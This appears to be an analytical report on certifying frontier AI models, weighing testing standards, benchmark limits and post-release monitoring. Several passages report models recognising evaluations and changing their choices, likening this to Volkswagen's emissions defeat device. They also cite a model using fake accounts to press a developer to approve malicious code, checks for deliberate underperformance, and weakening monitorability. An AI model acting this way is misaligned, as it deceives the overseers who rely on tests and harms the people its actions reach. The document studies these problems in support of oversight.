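| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

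A regulator with the power to block a model needs a way to decide which models are dangerous. If INCITS 594 existed by then and was strict enough, the regulator would have a reason to consider it, because the 1995 statute directs federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical. Timing could be a problem here too, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is five doublings on METR's trend.

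The government is already intervening in model releases without a published standard. According to ARI, the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. In August, ARI described the criteria for such decisions as "unspecified". Even an imperfect standard would let developers know in advance what is expected of them and let outsiders check whether the government treats companies alike.

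### Developers as authors of their own rule

ARI accepts that developers should advise on the rules, because they have the deepest technical expertise, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". The INCITS standard would be voluntary, but a law could make it binding after developers have helped write it.

Money gives companies influence over this process, as it does in the European committees. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week. Mueller and Yoo warn that less technical participants may not notice when a design choice serves a company's interests. A large developer could also support expensive requirements that do little for safety but keep smaller rivals out of the market. This influence can make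 a standard too strict in some places and too weak in others.

ANSI's rules on balance limit developers' influence, but how much depends on how INCITS classifies the project and its members. An interest group can usually hold no more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, but for other standards it only has to stay short of a majority. On a committee of 30, developers could hold up to 10 seats if the project counts as a safety standard and up to 15 if it doesn't. It's also hard to decide who counts as a developer, because a company like Microsoft both builds AI models and buys them from others.

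Even a balanced committee can overrule the public's representatives. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, a proposal passes even though most of the civil society groups, which hold 15 per cent of the seats, object. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead, which would protect civil society groups but also give developers a veto.

The main defence of developers' role is that nobody else knows enough. Their staff see how models fail, which safeguards users get around and what the next model can do. Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can hire enough people with this knowledge when new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry. They add that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build on the models have different interests, so industry rarely takes a single position. This is a fair point about industry in general,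 but only a handful of companies would have to meet a frontier standard, and their interests are closer on how strict it should be.

Developers also don't have all the relevant knowledge. OpenAI says in its own proposal that the federal government has abilities no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. CAISI has tested models from several developers, whereas each developer mostly sees its own. Academics and security researchers regularly get past safeguards in ways the developers had missed.

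As with bias in the European standards, technical expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Firm A's engineers may know better than anyone how a criminal could get past its filter, but not how much risk a hospital's patients should bear for the sake of the firm's product. The committee could let a regulator set that limit, but no American regulator yet has a clear legal mandate to do so for frontier models.

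## Whether tests of frontier models can support a certificate

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would need tests to identify them. Developers, government institutes and non-profits already run many such tests, which they call evaluations. But a certificate has to be credible to people who didn't take part in the testing and can't easily repeat it, so a test that is good enough for a developer's own decisions may not be good enough to support a certificate.

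### What a sound test provides

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, requires methods that suit their purpose, comparison with other laboratories where possible, and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty. Under measurement theory, a test should also measure what people care about. The table divides these requirements into five properties and illustrates them with the test of the kettle's leakage current and a frontal crash test from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

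| Property | Leakage current | Frontal crash test |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | Milliamperes through a circuit that imitates a human body | Forces and movements that sensors record in a dummy |
| A repeatable procedure | Fixed voltage and operating conditions | 40 mph into a barrier that covers 40 per cent of the car's width |
| Agreement between laboratories | Several laboratories measure one sample and compare results | Laboratories use the same dummy and calibrate it in the same way |
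| Known uncertainty | Calibration shows how far the meter can be off | Repeated tests show how much the readings vary |
| A link to behaviour in use | Experiments show what current people feel and what can stop a heart | Drivers of cars rated "good" are 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor" |

Measurement uncertainty matters most when a reading is close to a limit. If a meter shows a kettle leaking 0.72 milliamperes but could be off by 0.05, the true figure may be above the limit of 0.75. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must therefore have a rule for such cases. A strict rule would pass only readings up to 0.70.

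Even a good crash test mainly provides evidence about the crash it simulates. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashed seven small SUVs at the passenger's front corner. All seven had its top rating for crashes at the driver's front corner, but only one would have earned that rating on the passenger's side. Some makers had strengthened only the driver's side, which the original test hit.

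### What the score measures

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is probably the most careful attempt to put frontier models on a scale. The result depends on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) acknowledged that updating its task suite in January slightly changed what it was estimating.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale.

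That objection is serious for claims about how fast AI is improving, but less so for certificates. A pass mark needs a score that rises with the danger, even if in unequal steps, and a reason to put the limit at one point rather than another. That reason is missing, because nobody has shown at what time horizon a model could help someone shut down a hospital.

METR's time horizon estimates are more uncertain than a laboratory testing kettles would accept. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long people take to complete it, sometimes using only a few attempts. If those human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could move by a factor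 of 2.3 in either direction.

Suppose a rule set the limit at 40 hours and a model scored 27. With an error of that size, the true figure could be from 12 to 62 hours. A strict laboratory would pass only models that scored below about 17.

### Prompts, tools and effort

A model's abilities depend on how people use it, unlike a kettle's leakage current, which is the same whoever plugs it in. Ziosi and colleagues point to the effects of context, prompting, connections to tools and interactions with other systems.

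The result also depends on how many attempts the laboratory allows. Suppose Firm A's model finds a usable flaw in a program on 20 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent, while one that allows ten will report 89 per cent if the attempts are independent. Both procedures are repeatable if the laboratory fixes the model version, instructions, tools and computing budget and runs enough trials to average out chance. But criminals can choose their own tools and make as many attempts as they can afford.

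A test for a dangerous ability is supposed to find the most that anyone could get the model to do. One success proves that the model has the ability, but repeated failures may mean that the model lacks it, that the testers wrote poor prompts or stopped too soon, or that the model held back. A crash test doesn't have this problem because it sets the speed and the barrier.

Evaluators try to rule out the other explanations. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had an AI review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. Asking was sensible, but it means METR's conclusion rested partly on what OpenAI told it.

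METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged, with uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. A certifier can't easily turn such a hedged judgment into a pass.

Testers can narrow the gap by giving themselves more help than an attacker would have, for instance by training a copy of the model to find software flaws. If the copy still misses simple, well-known flaws, the model is unlikely to help a criminal find new ones. But each year, fewer frontier models are that weak.

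### Benchmarks that fill up or leak

A benchmark saturates when models complete nearly all of it. If one model solves 98 tasks out of 100 and the next solves 99, the test can't show whether the second is slightly better or far better. Saturation is a more serious problem for a safety limit, because the score no longer gives any upper bound on what the model can do.

METR reported in January that its updated test suite had relatively few tasks that challenged the latest models. By March, METR (2026) was warning that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

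METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but still concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Long tasks take a lot of human time to calibrate. If three people each attempt 40 tasks that take 27 hours each, METR needs 3,240 hours of skilled work, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time, before it tests a single model.

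Open-ended tasks also need someone to judge the answers. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another laboratory might judge the same answers differently.

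Another problem is that test questions and answers on the internet may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. A laboratory can keep its questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether they are any good. The laboratory would probably have to publish its method and a sample of old questions, and write new questions for each round of testing.

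### Whether two laboratories would agree

In ordinary testing, a coordinator sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their results. This should be easy to organise for models, since a developer can give ten laboratories access to the same version in an afternoon, but the testing methods are less ready. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, belongs to a ten-member international network that has run joint tests since 2024. The network completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

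Singapore has proposed an international document on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), EnterpriseSG, the country's enterprise and standards agency, calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. SC 42, the international AI committee, was due to discuss it in Singapore in April.

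The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* would set shared terms, the concerns a test has to cover, ways to interpret results, and what to document. It covers systems that take text and return text, so it may not help much with agents that operate a browser or spend money. Its red teaming includes only attacks through prompts, not others such as tampering with training data.

The proposal also rules out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes the document easier to agree on and slower to go out of date, but it limits the "reproducible" and "comparable" results that Singapore wants. Suppose one laboratory tries 200 harmful prompts and another tries 200,000, and neither gets a dangerous answer. Both could conform to the document, but by the 3/n rule the first can claim a failure rate below 1.5 per cent and the second one below 0.0015 per cent, for prompts like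 those they used.

*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a record from the Serbian national body ISS, shows that voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025. ISO lists the proposal as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is a Technical Specification, so it needs only one ballot. ISO (2025), an overview of AI testing in the same series, came out in November 2025 and applies existing software testing standards to AI.

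In October, BSI launched a set of AI assurance schemes without waiting for the new document. One of the schemes covers the performance of large language models (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

### When the model recognises the test

A test can measure a defined quantity with a repeatable procedure, agreement between laboratories and a small uncertainty, and still reveal very little about how a product performs in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. In a 2014 study, engineers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times that limit on the road.

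Volkswagen installed software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The company admitted this in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, and any other laboratory would have got the same result.

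AI models can recognise tests too. AISI found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals it is supposed to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

Test results are weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such behaviour is below 0.3 per cent, provided the trials resemble real use. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and suspicion can change what it does, only the other 40 are good evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the bound rises to 7.5 per cent. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, for instance if they were the dullest scenarios and gave the model little opportunity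 to do harm.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and could act the same whether or not it does. It might also consider this during much of its ordinary work, in which case the trials would resemble use.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator examined readouts of the models' internal states. In 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, these indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know how far to discount the rest of the safety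 results.

Specialists already disagree about how to interpret test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. A certifier would need to know which explanation is right, since only better training would make the models safer in use.

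In an earlier case, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited evaluation awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum post by Ivanov.

The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Regulators could also measure car exhaust on the road, which the EU now requires for new types of car. The equivalent for a model is to study what it does for real customers. That works for common behaviour, such as flattering users, but not for behaviour that might occur once in ten million tasks or only when the stakes are high.

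Testers can also make the test more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates real working environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used such simulations to check whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment, and testers should probably report this for every alignment test.

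Evaluators can also alter a model's internal states during a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this, and that without it they and governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. A good result would still need some interpretation, because the altered model isn't quite the one customers use.

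### A certificate for last month's model

A test report covers the item that the laboratory tested. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 were based on a pre-release snapshot. METR recorded them on 23 September and published them on 9 November. After a release, a developer may retrain the model, change its instructions or loosen a filter, and customers connect it to new tools. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but concedes that the present system consists almost entirely of pre-release checks and has little means of observing models in use.

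One remedy is to list the changes that trigger a new test. Because such a list can miss a change that looks minor, a developer could instead run a short set of tests after every change, and the full set if any score moves by more than a fixed amount.

Such a trigger has to compare each version with the last one that went through full testing. Suppose full testing is due whenever a score rises by 5 per cent. Ten updates that each raise the score by 4 per cent would together raise it by 48 per cent, but they would never set off the trigger if the developer compared each version with the previous one. Using too many short tests leads to unnecessary full tests. With 20 independent short tests, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 64 per cent of harmless updates would trigger a full test.

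Continuous monitoring collects data on the model in use, so it avoids the gap between test conditions and actual use. But the number of incidents is hard to interpret without a record of how often people used the model, because twelve dangerous answers in a million conversations call for a different response than twelve in a hundred million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers must decide before deployment what to record, because they may be unable to recover the information later.

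Monitoring is also getting harder. Many monitors are AI models that read another model's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report from December, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers also can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Even when monitoring works, it may detect catastrophic misuse only after the misuse has begun.

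Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than either method allows, including versions that only staff use, internal logs and changes that have not yet reached customers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation audit several developers in this way, because current disclosures rely mostly on the developers' own tests.

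The main drawback is that evaluators are limited in what they can disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more internal information than in its test of Mythos 5.2. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is a useful condition for any such arrangement.

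Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment, so readers have to trust METR. A kettle's technical file is also confidential, but anyone who doubts it can buy the same kettle and measure the current. Who pays the assessor therefore matters more for a frontier model than for a kettle.

The three methods work best together. Triggers can determine when to repeat the standard tests, monitoring can show whether those tests missed something, and embedded evaluators can check that the developer reports changes and incidents honestly. A certificate could then lapse automatically when a trigger is met, instead of lasting three years like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

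### What a certificate could truthfully state

If Firm A asked a competent laboratory for a certificate today, the laboratory could support some statements and would have to refuse others.

| Statement | Can current tests support it? |
|---|---|
| "We carried out this procedure on this version on these dates" | Yes, if the laboratory keeps good records |
| "The model found 34 of 100 flaws with these tools and this budget" | Yes, for that set-up |
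| "The model can find previously unknown flaws" | Yes, because one confirmed success is enough |
| "The filter refused more of these harmful requests than the last version did" | Yes, if neither version had seen the requests in training |
| "The model can't help anyone attack a hospital" | Only for a model that is clearly too weak, after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities |
| "The model will behave in use as it did in our tests" | No, unless someone has measured how recognising a test affects it |
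| "The chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1 per cent a year" | No, because this also depends on attackers and on methods they haven't invented yet |

A buyer might still mistake the first statement for the last. The laboratory can make this less likely by stating the version, the set-up and an expiry date on the certificate, and by listing the dangers it didn't test for.

Tests give firmer grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. If Firm A's model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, a regulator can ask for stronger safeguards without knowing the exact success rate or whether the model suspected a test. The regulator learns much less if the model fails to break in.
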